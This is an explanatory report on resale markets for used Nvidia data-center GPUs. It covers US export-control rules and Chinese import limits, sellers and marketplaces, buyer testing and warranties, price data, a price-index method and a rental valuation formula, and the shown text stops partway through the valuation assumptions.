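# Secondary and gray markets for used data-center GPUs

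## What is a used data-center GPU, and when is its resale illegal?

A data-center GPU (graphics processing unit) is a processor built for AI work in server racks. GPUs were originally made for video games, but the models covered here have no display output. Most used ones were designed by Nvidia, an American company. Cloud companies, universities and AI developers buy them new and run them for some years. When these owners upgrade, downsize or go bankrupt, the hardware usually still works and is resold through a broker, an auction, an online listing or, in China, a stall in a Shenzhen electronics market.

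A resale is any sale of a chip after it has been sold new to its first end user through Nvidia's own channels. Most resales are legal, but one can be illegal, mainly because of where the chip is going. Since October 2022, the US government has required a license to send the more powerful models to China, and the requirement still applies when a chip gets old or changes owner.

### The chips and the forms they come in

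Four models appear repeatedly in the trade. Nvidia publishes no price list for them and sells most of them inside larger systems, so the prices below, for a single new chip in the United States, are approximate.

| Chip | Year | Memory | Rough price when new | US rule for China, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 | 40 or 80 GB | $10,000–15,000 | License required; case-by-case review if it ships from the US |
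| H100 | 2022 | 80 GB in most versions | $25,000–40,000 | Same as the A100 |
| H200 | 2024 | 141 GB | $30,000–40,000 | Same as the A100 |
| B300 | 2025 | 288 GB | $40,000–50,000 | License required; the government presumes denial |

The H100 and H200 both belong to Nvidia's Hopper generation, and the H200 is essentially an H100 with more and faster memory. What follows is mostly about used A100s and H100s. The B300 is too new to have much of a used market, but it matters to the gray market, where buyers want it unopened.

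A listing for "an H100" can mean several different objects. The simplest is a PCIe card, a board that slides into the standard expansion slot of an ordinary server. A university lab with a free slot, a strong enough power supply and good airflow can install one in an afternoon. (The airflow matters because these cards carry no fans and rely on the server's.)

An SXM module has the same kind of processor as a PCIe card, but it bolts onto a baseboard designed by Nvidia instead of plugging into a standard slot. The socket changes between generations, so an H100 module does not fit an A100 baseboard. The usual baseboard holds eight modules and switch chips that connect them. In the H100 generation, each GPU can exchange data with the other seven at up to 900 gigabytes per second, compared with about 128 through a PCIe slot of the same period. GPUs training a large model exchange data constantly,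 so buyers who train models want the boards, while buyers with smaller jobs can use cards.

The last form is the complete server, which has processors, network cards, power supplies and cooling built around the baseboard. Nvidia's own eight-GPU H100 server weighs about 130 kilograms and draws up to 10 kilowatts, several times what a household socket can supply.

The form of a resold chip determines who can use it. Almost anyone with a server room can use a card. A loose SXM module is nearly useless to that same person, even at a low price per GPU. Its main buyers are people who own a baseboard with a dead module and refurbishers who rebuild whole boards. A full server requires data-center power and cooling, but it takes the least expertise to put back to work.

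### Secondary, gray and black markets

The secondary market covers all resale after the first sale, such as a US university buying a refurbished A100 from a dealer in Texas. The university needs no export license because the chip stays in the country.

The gray market is trade outside the maker's authorized channels. An unauthorized dealer who sells an H100 to a company in Ohio is trading on the gray market even though the chip is new. The sale may breach the contract of a distributor earlier in the supply chain, and Nvidia may refuse to honor the warranty, but neither is a crime.

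The black market is trade that breaks export controls or some other law. It includes any shipment of an H100 to China without a license, whether the chip is new or used. Prosecutors have brought smuggling cases over such shipments.

News reports use "gray" and "black" interchangeably, which is confusing because the same chip can pass through all of these markets in a month. The sealed H100 in Ohio is a lawful gray-market good until its new owner ships it to Shenzhen. A seller can also break the law without shipping anything abroad, because US regulations forbid selling a controlled item while knowing that the buyer is about to export it illegally. The dealer's knowledge in the first transaction can therefore matter as much as the chip's destination.

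### What US rules require

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, released the first broad rule on advanced AI chips on October 7, 2022. Nvidia had disclosed at the end of August that the government was requiring licenses to export A100s and H100s to China.

The export controls continue to apply to a chip no matter how many times it is resold. They cover exports from the United States, reexports from one foreign country to another, and "in-country transfers", which are changes of end user or end use inside one foreign country. Wear does not exempt a chip, because the rules are based on what a model can compute, and a five-year-old A100 that still works computes as much as it did when new.

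The rules use a measure called total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations a chip performs per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it operates on. An A100 performs 624 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 624 × 8 = 4,992. That is 4 percent above the control threshold, which has been 4,800 since late 2023. The H100 and H200 both have a TPP of about 15,800.

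For more than three years, the bureau reviewed applications for China under a presumption of denial, meaning it rejected them by default. On January 15, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some chips to case-by-case review, provided their TPP is below 21,000 and their memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The rule names the H200 as an example. It does not name the A100 or H100, but the policy also covers "less advanced chips", and both are well under the two limits, with bandwidths of roughly 2,000 and 3,350 gigabytes per second. The B300 exceeds both limits, with a bandwidth of 8,000 gigabytes per second and a TPP well above 30,000.

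A used A100 or H100 can therefore go to China legally with a license, but the bureau seems to have written the conditions with manufacturers in mind. The applicant must report how many units of the model have gone to customers in the United States, and total shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half of that number. A dealer in used A100s does not know Nvidia's shipment figures. The applicant must also certify that the export will not delay any American order, and an independent US laboratory must test a sample from every shipment before export. Finally, the chip must have been "commercially available in the United States" when the rule came out, which leaves some room for argument about a model as old as the A100.

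More important for the used trade, the easier policy covers only exports from the United States to end users in China or Macau. Reexports and in-country transfers still face a presumption of denial. A Dubai cloud company selling its old H100s to a buyer in Shanghai therefore faces a stricter policy than a Virginia company selling the same chips. The presumption also applies to sales to Chinese-headquartered companies outside China, so the buyer's parent company matters as well as the delivery address.

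The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since November 19, mainly restricts the remote supply of computing power to Chinese companies. Its summary of changes lists none to the January policy, but the rule also affects resale by adding a license requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion (sending a chip to a buyer or country other than the declared one). According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the requirement covers transactions within those countries as well as shipments to them. A Singapore firm that sells used H100s to another local firm now needs a US license, unless the buyer has an American parent and the seller meets the reporting rules.

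### What China lets in

A chip with an American export license must still clear Chinese customs, and since the January rule Beijing has often been stricter than Washington. All the evidence here concerns new H200s.

The United States approved sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China in six months, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). The approved chips are made in Taiwan but must be shipped to China from the United States, where they incur a 25 percent tariff. China also limits imports of the chips because it wants its companies to depend less on American technology. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that the US allows each approved company up to 100,000 chips, and that most of this allowance must stay outside mainland China.

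Accounts differ on how many H200s have reached mainland China. Tencent and ByteDance each received about 10,000 in August but could use them only in Hong Kong, according to Fadilpasic's *Nvidia Finally Breaks Back Into The Chinese Market, But There's A Catch* (2026). EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) reports that some H200s had reached the mainland by November and cites an October university procurement result listing two of the cards. Those two could have arrived with or without a license. Most of this reporting is consistent with small licensed batches entering the mainland while the bulk of the cards wait outside.

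The size of the Hong Kong stockpile is also uncertain. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) cites two unnamed people who said that about 600,000 H200s were there in early November. But Nvidia booked $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper sales to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, which is about 80,000 chips at $30,000 each. Earlier sales, or stock that Nvidia has not yet counted as sold, might explain part of the gap, but the 600,000 figure deserves some caution.

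Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors on November 17 that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China and had no current plans to resume, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). She gave no reason. The January policy remains in force as of December 2026, so the legal route still exists, although Nvidia was its main user.

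The two governments also treat the Hong Kong stockpile differently, because US export controls count Hong Kong as part of China and Chinese customs does not. An H200 that moves from a Hong Kong warehouse to Shenzhen without Beijing's approval is contraband under Chinese law. Under US rules the chip was already in China, so what matters is whether the new holder is the one named on the license.

Used chips are also subject to China's rules on importing machinery and electronics. The Ministry of Commerce's *机电产品进口管理办法* (2008), which sets out those rules, defines a product as used if someone has refurbished it or operated it beyond testing, or if its quality-guarantee period has expired, even if it is still in its box. The definition includes parts and components. The ministry prohibits some imports and restricts others, and its *公布禁止进口的旧机电产品目录调整有关事项* (2018) lists the used goods it bans, by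 customs code. A bare module and a complete server may have different codes, so an importer cannot assume that clearance for one covers the other.

### A100s that were in China before the controls

Nvidia launched the A100 in May 2020 and sold it legally in China for more than two years. Many of those chips are still there. If a Beijing internet company retires some of them and a dealer sells them to a laboratory in Wuhan, neither the original import nor the resale involves smuggling, because the chips entered China legally and never left.

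The Wuhan sale may still violate American rules. It changes the end user inside China, which makes it an in-country transfer, and the bureau states that such transfers of advanced chips to Chinese-headquartered entities need a license. The January text on license review makes no exception for chips that arrived before October 2022, so on a literal reading the sale needs a license, which the bureau would presumably refuse. The practical risk to the buyer and seller is small, however, because both are in China, whose government does not enforce US export controls. These chips can safely be described as not smuggled, but whether their sale is legal depends on which country's law is meant.

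There is no comparable stock of H100s. The controls took effect just as Nvidia was starting to deliver the H100 in volume, so any in mainland China were imported either under a license or in violation of the controls. The A800 and H800 fall between the two cases. Nvidia made these versions for China, with slower links between chips to comply with the 2022 limits, and sold them there until the bureau tightened the limits in October 2023.

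This makes an A100 in a Chinese sales record hard to interpret. In *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*, C4ADS, an American nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, reviewed Chinese procurement contracts from July 2025 to January 2026. It found that a state-owned telecommunications institute had bought four A100s from a supplier that was not an authorized Nvidia distributor. C4ADS presents the purchase as part of a pattern of restricted procurement, which it may be, but does not say when the chips arrived in China. The contract would look the same if a Chinese cloud company had bought the four A100s openly in 2021 and resold them in 2025.

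## Who sells used A100s and H100s, and how does a sale work?

The largest cloud companies, such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, are the main source of used A100s and H100s, according to Philpot's *Used GPUs for AI*. When they install a newer generation, they sell the old servers directly or pass them to an IT disposal firm. Businesses that close an AI project also sell, as do Bitcoin miners who bought GPUs as a sideline and want to leave that business. Philpot is the marketing director of Luxor Technology, which serves Bitcoin miners, and gives no sales volumes for any of these groups.

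The largest cloud companies may not have sold many H100s, or even A100s, so far. Microsoft stopped renting out servers with V100s, the generation before the A100, in September 2025, about seven and a half years after the V100's launch. If it keeps its A100s as long, they will stay in service until late 2027. Amazon disclosed in a filing that it had retired some servers early in 2024, but IntuitionLabs' *Used AI GPU Prices 2026* (2026) notes that the filing does not show whether they contained GPUs or were resold.

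Owners also have a good reason to keep their GPUs. CoreWeave, a neocloud (a company whose main business is renting out GPUs), rented out some of its H100s again at 95 percent of the original price when their first contracts expired, according to Philpot. He expects the hardware that cloud companies are installing now to reach the secondary market between 2028 and 2030.

Some GPUs on the secondary market have never been used. In December 2025, a seller on Reddit offered three unopened H100 SXM modules, still under the manufacturer's warranty, for $18,000 each. Owners can end up with unused GPUs when a project is cancelled or they order too many.

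IT-disposal firms do much of the work of moving equipment from one owner to the next. They buy it in bulk, wipe the storage drives, test the equipment and resell what still works. Liquidation auctioneers do similar business when a whole site closes. Heritage Global Partners' *Data Center & IT Equipment Auctions & Asset Sales* lists upgrades, moves to the cloud, closures and corporate restructuring as the reasons the equipment it sells comes to market.

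### Failed companies and their lenders

Many neoclouds have borrowed heavily to buy GPUs, using the chips as collateral. CoreWeave alone owes $18.8 billion on such loans, according to *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth* (McNulty, 2026). As investors worried about neocloud debt in October 2026, The Information's *Neocloud Shakeout Looms, and Nvidia Has a Lot to Lose* asked how many of these companies the market could support. If several failed at once, their lenders might put many used GPUs up for sale.

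But a failed neocloud's chips may well stay where they are. An expert interviewed in *What happens if your neocloud fails?* (Kulp, 2026) expected that the hardware might be sold or come under new control, probably at a new price, but would not disappear. Dismantling a cluster stops its rental income until somebody reinstalls it. The lenders behind a $5 billion loan to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, negotiated the right to take over its 200,000-GPU cluster near Memphis and rent it out until they recover their money. Nvidia also makes failures less likely. In 2026 it began guaranteeing some neoclouds a minimum revenue on their GPUs in return for a share of any revenue above it, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis (2026).

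Lenders want to be able to sell the GPUs they accept as collateral. Banks and investors assign Nvidia's chips a lower collateral value than Nvidia does, according to Reuters' *Nvidia's bet that its chips can finance the AI boom* (2026). In November 2026, creditors backing a $43 billion purchase of new Nvidia chips for lease to SpaceX wanted assurance that they could resell the chips after a default. Morales (2026) reported in *Lenders back SpaceX's $43 billion Nvidia GPU deal* that they were worried SpaceX might launch the chips into orbit.

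An American lender that seizes collateral can usually sell it without going to court under Article 9 of the Uniform Commercial Code, the state law on secured loans. The lender must first notify the borrower and other creditors with a registered claim on the goods, and ten days' notice is enough for business equipment. It can then hold a public auction or find a buyer privately. Such a sale typically takes 30 to 40 days, according to the law firm Fredrikson.

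Another law firm, Barclay Damon, notes that a lender may buy the goods itself at a public auction, but may buy them in a private sale only if they normally trade on a recognized market or have widely published standard prices. Used GPUs probably do not meet that test yet, so a lender that wanted to buy its own collateral would need an auction. Few people might hear of it, since DailyDAC, a website that publishes notices of such sales, says that sellers do not widely advertise many of them.

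There appears to be no public record of an insolvency or foreclosure sale of A100s or H100s. Some may have happened anyway, since lenders can sell quietly. A possible case is Genesis Cloud, a Munich neocloud with 24 employees that started renting out H100s in November 2023. Bizety's *The Fall of Neocloud Provider Genesis Cloud* describes its apparent closure, but there seems to be no published account of what happened to the H100s.

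The nearest precedent is a sale of Bitcoin mining machines, not GPUs. The cryptocurrency lender BlockFi filed for bankruptcy in November 2022. The court later let it sell about 6,376 machines to an investment fund for $4.7 million, according to Unlock Blockchain. That is about $740 per machine. BlockFi had seized roughly 400 of them from borrowers. The sale needed a judge's approval, so the public court papers show the buyer's name, the quantity and the price. A neocloud that sold its GPUs in bankruptcy court would probably leave a similar record.

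### Where buyers and sellers meet

Brokered sales are the least visible to outsiders. A broker matches a buyer with a seller, often without owning or inspecting the hardware, and the parties negotiate by phone or private message. Several brokers may offer the same servers at once, so a buyer who receives five offers of 500 H100s cannot assume that 2,500 are for sale. Philpot warns that private deals can close well below publicly listed prices.

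Refurbishers often advertise the exact configuration of their stock but keep the price private. Exit Technologies' *Buy Used A100 80G For less* offers A100s in multiples of eight, either loose or installed in servers, to buyers who fill in a form. Procurri's *NVIDIA DGX A100 Servers available!* offers Nvidia's own eight-GPU A100 server in the same way.

On eBay, anyone can see the asking price, the stated condition, the part numbers and the seller's name. The final price is harder to get. When IntuitionLabs tried to collect eBay's records of completed sales automatically, the site blocked the requests. eBay excluded one used server with V100 chips from its purchase protection program, so buyers may want to check what protection comes with a large purchase.

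Several companies opened more organized marketplaces in 2026. Compute Exchange, which already arranged rentals of GPU capacity, started a service for used and refurbished hardware on July 17, according to SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026). Buyers submit a request and the company matches them with suppliers, so it works more like a brokerage than a stock exchange. The company reported requests ranging from hundreds to tens of thousands of GPUs. These requests may not have led to purchases, and the same buyer may have sent one to several sellers.

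Compute Exchange's chief executive, Carmen Li, also founded Silicon Data, which sells GPU price indexes. The exchange publishes price ranges for used chips, but IntuitionLabs notes that these ranges come from supplier quotes and broker data rather than completed sales.

Two other marketplaces work similarly. Stoa's *The market behind AI hardware* describes one where approved dealers compete to fill a buyer's request. In August 2026 Nodestream (2026), part of the Bitcoin mining company Blockware, announced one that lists A100s and H100s with a price, quantity, location and delivery time for each offer. Users must pass identity and financial checks to enter. Nodestream says its trading desk has closed $330 million of hardware deals, though Blockware's history suggests that many were for mining machines. Nodestream is also an authorized reseller for several server makers, so new and used hardware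 are listed together.

All three promise more transparency than brokers offer, and approved buyers may well get it, but everyone else has gained little so far. For example, Stoa's website compares a $1.95 million order with a $2.10 million private deal for the same 64 H100s, but labels the figures as illustrative.

### The 9,600-GPU listing on eBay

In October 2026, Core 4 Solutions, a Minnesota reseller, listed a decommissioned 300-rack cluster on eBay for $59.7 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *IT vendor lists massive $60 million AI supercomputer on eBay* (October 28). The cluster contained 9,600 A100s and 4,200 AMD server processors, and the listing may be the largest public offer of used A100s on record.

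The exact price works out to $6,219 for each of the 9,600 GPUs, or $6,250 if the total is rounded to $60 million. Both figures include the racks, processors, memory and network cards, so the GPUs alone cost less. HardverFokusz.hu's *AI szuperszámítógépet árulnak az eBay-en* (2026) reports that each server held eight A100s, two processors and a terabyte of memory, which makes 1,200 GPU servers with 2,400 processors. The other 1,800 processors were probably in servers without GPUs, which a buyer would also be paying for.

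The memory could account for a noticeable part of the price. The cluster had about 1.4 million gigabytes of it, and Philpot reports that server memory became much more expensive from late 2025. At an assumed resale price of $5 per gigabyte, the memory would be worth $7 million, or about $730 per GPU.

It is not clear whether anyone bought the cluster. Eleven eBay users were watching the listing when HardverFokusz.hu reported on it. Three days later, on October 31, PCWPlus.hu's *Közel 20 milliárd forintért vehetsz magadnak 10 ezer Nvidia chipet* still described it as for sale, and no report of a sale seems to have followed. The $59.7 million is an asking price and may be well above what a buyer would pay.

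The listing may have been mainly an advertisement. It offered free ground shipping, or overnight delivery for $50, which cannot be a serious quote for 300 racks. A Core 4 employee wrote in *Core 4 Hardware Deals* (2024), a web-hosting forum post, that much of the company's stock was on eBay but that people who asked directly could often get a better price. If someone bought the racks that way, the public would see only that the listing had ended.

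Core 4 Solutions also offers a smaller cluster of 240 A100s on its own website. The company lists part numbers for the network cards and GPUs, so an engineer can confirm that the GPUs are 80 GB SXM modules. The servers need liquid cooling and a 48-volt rack, so a buyer could not install them in ordinary air-cooled racks.

### A lawful sale, step by step

Suppose a neocloud in Oregon wants to buy eight used H100 servers (64 GPUs), and a cloud company in Texas has eight to sell. The servers will stay in the United States, so the sale needs no export license.

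To request quotes, the buyer writes down whether it wants SXM or PCIe GPUs, how many, in what condition and by what date. On Stoa, dealers answer with firm quotes, and accepting one creates a binding trade. A private broker may offer only an indicative price, which can change once the buyer is ready to pay.

The seller wants to know that the buyer has the money, and the buyer wants to know that the seller is a real company with the right to sell. Nodestream checks both sides' identities, looks for signs of money laundering and asks for proof of funds. It also screens for export-control problems, which can arise even in a domestic sale.

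To prove that the GPUs exist, the seller sends a list of serial numbers and recent photographs. If the servers are still running, the seller can also give the buyer a temporary login. This is the best time to test them, because the buyer can see all 64 GPUs working together with proper power and cooling. Nodestream plans to sell some GPUs already installed in a data center, so they wouldn't have to be moved.

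**Testing and grading.** The market has no common grading standard. Stoa uses A for new, B for refurbished and C for used, so its grades describe a chip's history more than its measured condition. A refurbisher normally tests each unit, and buyers pay for that. Philpot puts the price of refurbished H100s 15 to 25 percentage points above that of used ones.

A report from SiliconX, a company that verifies used hardware, covers 24 H100s from three servers and appears to be a sample. Two of the GPUs had too many uncorrectable memory errors, and SiliconX assigned them to a smelter for an estimated $340 in recovered material. The testers wiped the servers' drives. The GPUs needed no wiping because their memory loses its contents when the power goes off.

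**Payment.** In escrow, a third party holds the buyer's money until the goods arrive. Stoa holds payment until delivery and records each stage of the sale, including inspection and final settlement. Without escrow, either the buyer pays before receiving the servers or the seller ships them before being paid. Nodestream secures its deals with a deposit and accepts bank transfers and cryptocurrency, both of which are hard to reverse.

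**Shipping and inspection.** Eight H100 servers weigh about a ton, so they travel by freight, usually insured for the full price. When they arrive, the buyer checks the serial numbers against the seller's list and repeats the tests, since modules can come loose or be damaged in transit. The escrow agent then releases the money.

### What a buyer can learn from the chip

Free Nvidia software makes it easy to check much of a GPU's condition. The command-line tool nvidia-smi displays identifying details and memory errors, and another program runs diagnostic tests that take from seconds to more than an hour.

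| What the buyer checks | What it can show | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Model and serial number | Whether the chip matches its label and the seller's list | Does not identify past owners |
| Memory error counts | Errors that the chip corrected, and those it could not | An administrator can reset some counters |
| Replaced memory rows | How many faulty rows of memory the chip has swapped for spares | Covers faults in the memory only |
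| Diagnostic tests | Whether the chip computes correctly under load | Can miss occasional faults |

A small number of corrected errors is normal. Uncorrectable errors are more serious because they can crash a job. A chip that has run out of spare memory rows usually needs replacing.

The hardest faults to find are those that do not stop the machine. McNulty describes one such fault, silent data corruption, in which a GPU produces wrong answers. A training run can then finish normally but produce a damaged model. If the fault appears once a week, an hour of testing will almost certainly miss it.

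A clean test also does not show how long the chip will last. The best public data come from Meta, which trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s for 54 days and counted 148 GPU failures and 72 failures of the GPUs' memory. That is a combined failure rate of about 9 percent a year. At that rate, the Oregon neocloud should expect about six failures among its 64 GPUs in the first year. However, Meta was counting interruptions to a demanding training run, and some of those GPUs may have worked again after a restart. Its chips were also fairly new, and no comparable public figure exists for H100s that have already run for three or four years.

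A used GPU's past use is harder to establish than a hard drive's. Drives record and display their total hours of operation, and Core 4's 2024 forum post advertised used drives with about 20,000 hours. Nvidia's standard tool shows no such total for a GPU, so the buyer has to rely on the seller's logs to know whether a chip spent three years training models around the clock or sat idle much of that time.

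The chip doesn't store a record of its owners. Nvidia or the server maker may be able to match a serial number to the original order, but later buyers and sellers have no duty to report a resale to either company. In the SiliconX report, the documented chain of custody covers only three days, from the chips' arrival on April 28 to the end of testing on April 30. A stolen H100 could pass the same tests as one that a cloud company sold with full paperwork, so a careful buyer also asks for the earlier invoices and checks that the serial numbers on them match.

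### Warranty and support after resale

A used GPU may still be under its original warranty, but the buyer has to check each unit. According to IntuitionLabs, Nvidia publishes no standard warranty period for the A100 or H100 and directs owners to an online form. The warranty on a complete server may come from the server's manufacturer and have different transfer rules. Most A100s are old enough that a typical three-year warranty would have expired.

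Resellers offer their own warranties, and the terms vary widely. Alta Technologies gives 90 days on most listings and offers some end users three years. ServerMonkey, another refurbisher, gives one year on most servers and 30 days on certain Dell and HPE models. ServerMonkey's warranty and Alta's three-year warranty cover only the original buyer, so they don't transfer if that buyer resells the hardware. At Meta's failure rate, one or two of the Oregon neocloud's six expected failures would fall within a 90-day warranty, and the company would have to pay for the rest.

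A used H100 without a warranty still runs the main AI software as a new one does, and Nvidia's drivers are free to download. Firmware and replacement parts can be harder to get, because Nvidia and some server makers reserve certain updates for customers with a support contract. Independent maintenance firms provide some of this support. Core 4, for example, sells a repair service with engineers across the United States. Some buyers also order a few extra modules as spares.

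## What do used A100s and H100s cost, and what do the prices say about supply?

Outside China, dealers valued a used A100 with 80 GB of memory at about $7,000 to $9,500 in the third quarter of 2026, and a used H100 at about $16,000 to $27,000. Some sellers ask for much less or much more. Nearly all published figures are asking prices or dealers' estimates, because buyers and sellers rarely disclose sale prices.

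H100 rental prices fell for almost two years, then rose steeply in 2026. Used H100s kept more of their value than most forecasters expected. The price recovery is good evidence that demand was strong and new chips were scarce, but it doesn't show how many used chips are on the market or who bought them.

### How far apart published prices are

Several companies publish prices, but they measure different things. IntuitionLabs collected asking prices from online forums and the ranges that Compute Exchange publishes. Hashrate Index's *Announcement* gives the median asking price of complete eight-GPU servers from vendors who post prices online. Barkr, which values collateral for lenders, published *GPU Resale vs Rental* (2026).

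| Goods | Condition | Price per GPU | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 40 GB, module | Used | $2,500 | Reddit comment, August 2026 (IntuitionLabs) |
| A100 40 GB, card | Used | $2,000–4,000 | Reddit comment, August 2026 (IntuitionLabs) |
| A100 40 GB | Refurbished | $7,800 | Philpot, early 2026 |
| A100 80 GB | Used | $7,000–9,500 | Compute Exchange, third quarter of 2026 (IntuitionLabs) |
| A100 80 GB, card | Not stated | $18,900 | Philpot, early 2026 |
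| A100, memory not stated | Used | $10,000–15,000 | Barkr, April 2026 |
| H100, card | Used | $16,000–20,000 | Compute Exchange, third quarter of 2026 (IntuitionLabs) |
| H100, module | Used | $22,000–27,000 | Compute Exchange, third quarter of 2026 (IntuitionLabs) |
| H100, form not stated | Used | $25,000–30,000 | Barkr, April 2026 |
| H100 in an eight-GPU server | Used | $18,750–22,500 | Philpot, early 2026 |
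| H100 in an eight-GPU server | Refurbished | $30,750 | Hashrate Index |

The highest A100 price is about nine times the lowest, partly because some A100s have 80 GB of memory and others have 40 GB. A language model with 30 billion parameters takes up about 60 GB at the usual 16-bit precision, so it fits on one 80 GB card but needs two 40 GB cards.

Prices also depend on whether the GPU is a module or a card, though the effect varies by buyer. IntuitionLabs reports that a Reddit user attributed the $2,500 price to how few hobbyists can use a loose module. Including a baseboard doesn't always raise the price per GPU. Philpot found one with eight A100s on eBay for $14,500, or about $1,800 per GPU. On Compute Exchange, where customers are mostly companies that can run full servers, the H100 module costs more than the card. The module is also faster, with higher power limits and faster memory.

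Selling GPUs in quantity can lower or raise the price of each one. One seller of V100S cards, an older model, asked $800 for one and $750 each for four or more. But companies prefer to buy GPUs by the server, and Barkr found in its early transaction data that eight-GPU servers sold about four times faster than single PCIe cards. A seller with eight matching H100s in a working server may therefore get more for each GPU than a seller with only one.

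The figures for used and refurbished H100s are roughly consistent, although the gap between them looks large. Hashrate Index puts a new eight-GPU H100 server at $324,438 and a refurbished one at 76 percent of that. If used hardware sells for 15 to 25 percentage points less than refurbished, as Philpot estimates, a used server should cost 51 to 61 percent of the new price. That is about $20,700 to $24,700 per GPU, which overlaps both Philpot's range for used servers and Compute Exchange's range for modules.

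None of this shows how far sale prices fall below asking prices, but data on that gap exist for rentals. In mid-October 2026, an index of actual H100 rental transactions stood at $2.74 an hour, 22 percent below the median advertised rate of $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The gap for used hardware could be larger or smaller, but listings probably overstate prices there too, because overpriced servers stay online for months while cheap ones disappear within days.

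Many companies that publish prices also want the reader's business. Big Data Supply's *Selling AI GPUs*, which encourages owners to sell, claims that used A100s keep 60 to 80 percent of their purchase price. The index company Silicon Data put the figure at about 25 percent in September 2026, according to *Доходность выше, чем у Bitcoin. ИИ-ускорители Nvidia B200 сейчас продаются дороже* (MPAK, 2026).

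These percentages also depend on the starting price. A quarter of a $12,000 A100 price is $3,000, well below Compute Exchange's estimate for the 80 GB version. But Nvidia launched its eight-GPU A100 server at $199,000, or about $24,900 per GPU, and a quarter of that is $6,219. Core 4 also asked $6,219 per GPU for its 9,600-GPU cluster on eBay, perhaps by coincidence.

Barkr puts used A100s at $10,000 to $15,000, about what a single chip cost new. That range may be right for 80 GB cards that dealers sell with a warranty, but it is too high for the market as a whole. Stoa shows $9,490 for an 80 GB A100 and $25,860 for an H100 module, close to Compute Exchange's figures. The match lends both sets of prices slight support, although both marketplaces may rely on quotes from the same dealers.

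### How a price index works

An average of listed prices can mislead because the mix of GPUs for sale changes from month to month. Suppose sellers list ten H100s at $28,000 and ten A100s at $10,000, for an average of $19,000. The next month every price rises by 10 percent, but sellers list only five H100s and fifteen A100s, so the average falls 16 percent to $15,950.

Barkr avoids this problem with a regression, a statistical method that separates the influences on a price. In its simplest form, the equation is:

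log(price) = model effect + month effect + error

The model effect measures how much more an H100 costs than an A100 in any month. The month effect measures how much higher or lower prices were that month for all models. In logarithms, equal percentage changes count equally, so a 10 percent rise adds 0.095 for either chip. In the example, the estimated month effect would be 0.095 regardless of how many H100s were for sale.

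To turn the month effects into an index, Barkr sets July 2024 to 100. The value for any later month is:

index = 100 × e^(month effect − July 2024 effect)

The index in the example would be 110. Barkr's actual index reached 118.2 in March 2026, so a given model cost about 18 percent more than 20 months earlier.

The index rose unevenly, reaching 113.9 in June 2025, falling to 105.5 in December and then recovering. It rose 7.65 percent in March 2026 alone, almost half of the total gain since July 2024. Because so few sales are visible in a single month, the peak may partly reflect which listings Barkr happened to collect.

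Barkr uses public listings and its own transaction data, but gives no count of either. The listings show asking prices, which can differ from what buyers pay. As far as Barkr describes it, the regression adjusts only for the chip model. If refurbished H100s replaced as-is ones in the listings, the index would rise even if no chip became more expensive. But the price of an H100 of constant age probably rose by more than the index, because the average used H100 was older in March 2026 than in July 2024.

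A single index for all models can also hide differences between them. Introl's *Secondary GPU Markets* put used 80 GB A100s at $12,000 to $18,000 in 2025, far above Compute Exchange's $7,000 to $9,500 a year later. The two publishers may have used different methods, but A100s may well have become cheaper while H100s and H200s raised the index.

Sources conflict similarly over 2024. Philpot reports that used H100s sold for as much as $50,000 in mid-2024 and that prices then fell sharply, while Barkr's index barely moved in the second half of the year. Perhaps only a few desperate buyers paid $50,000.

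Barkr argues in its report that GPU prices are stable and predictable. It sells valuations to lenders who accept GPUs as collateral, and those lenders will buy more valuations if they believe this. However, Barkr guarantees its valuations with backing from the insurer Munich Re, so overvaluing chips could cost it money. The index is useful evidence that used GPU prices did not collapse, but a lender would want to see the underlying sales before relying on the 18 percent figure.

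Companies that track rental prices also face the problem of changing samples. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes a system that rejects implausible price jumps and temporarily reuses a source's last accepted price when that source misses an hour. The system also combines market data with a survey of H100 contract prices. No comparable survey seems to exist for sales of used hardware.

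### What a used H100 is worth to a company that rents it out

A neocloud that buys a used GPU is mainly buying the right to its future rent. The most it should pay is the rent it expects to collect, less running costs, plus whatever the chip will fetch at the end. Money that arrives later is worth less, so the buyer discounts each year's income:

value = Σ (8,760 × u × pₜ − c) / (1 + r)ᵗ + S / (1 + r)ᵀ

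Here 8,760 is the number of hours in a year, u is the share of those hours when someone rents the chip, and pₜ is the hourly rent in year t. The yearly running cost is c, the discount rate is r, and S is the scrap value after T years. The symbol Σ means the buyer adds up the results for years 1 to T.

The rental platform Ornn put the H100 at $3.28 an hour on September 7, 2026, as 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, reported. The example below uses that rent and these assumptions:

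- Customers rent the chip 80 percent of the time. That was the average for A100s from March to September 2026, according to Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*.
- Running it costs $0.60 an hour, or $5,256 a year, whether or not anyone is renting it. About half pays for electricity and data-center space, and the rest for staff, repairs and spares.
- The chip has four years of useful life left.
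- The discount rate is 10 percent, roughly what CoreWeave pays on its unsecured bonds according to Nishball, Cheang and Fong (2026), in *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity*.
- The chip finally sells for $700, close to the recent asking prices for V100s, a model that is now nine years old.

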